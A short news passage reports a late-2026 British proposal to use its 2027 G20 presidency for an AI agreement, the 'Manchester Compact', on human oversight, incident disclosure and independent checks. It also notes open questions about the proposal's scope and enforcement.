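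On 30 November 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham's office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a broader agreement on AI, the "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The proposed checks come closer to outside testing than anything in the UN drafts or the known American and Chinese commitments. But it is unclear whether they would apply to weapons, who would carry them out or whether a government could refuse them.
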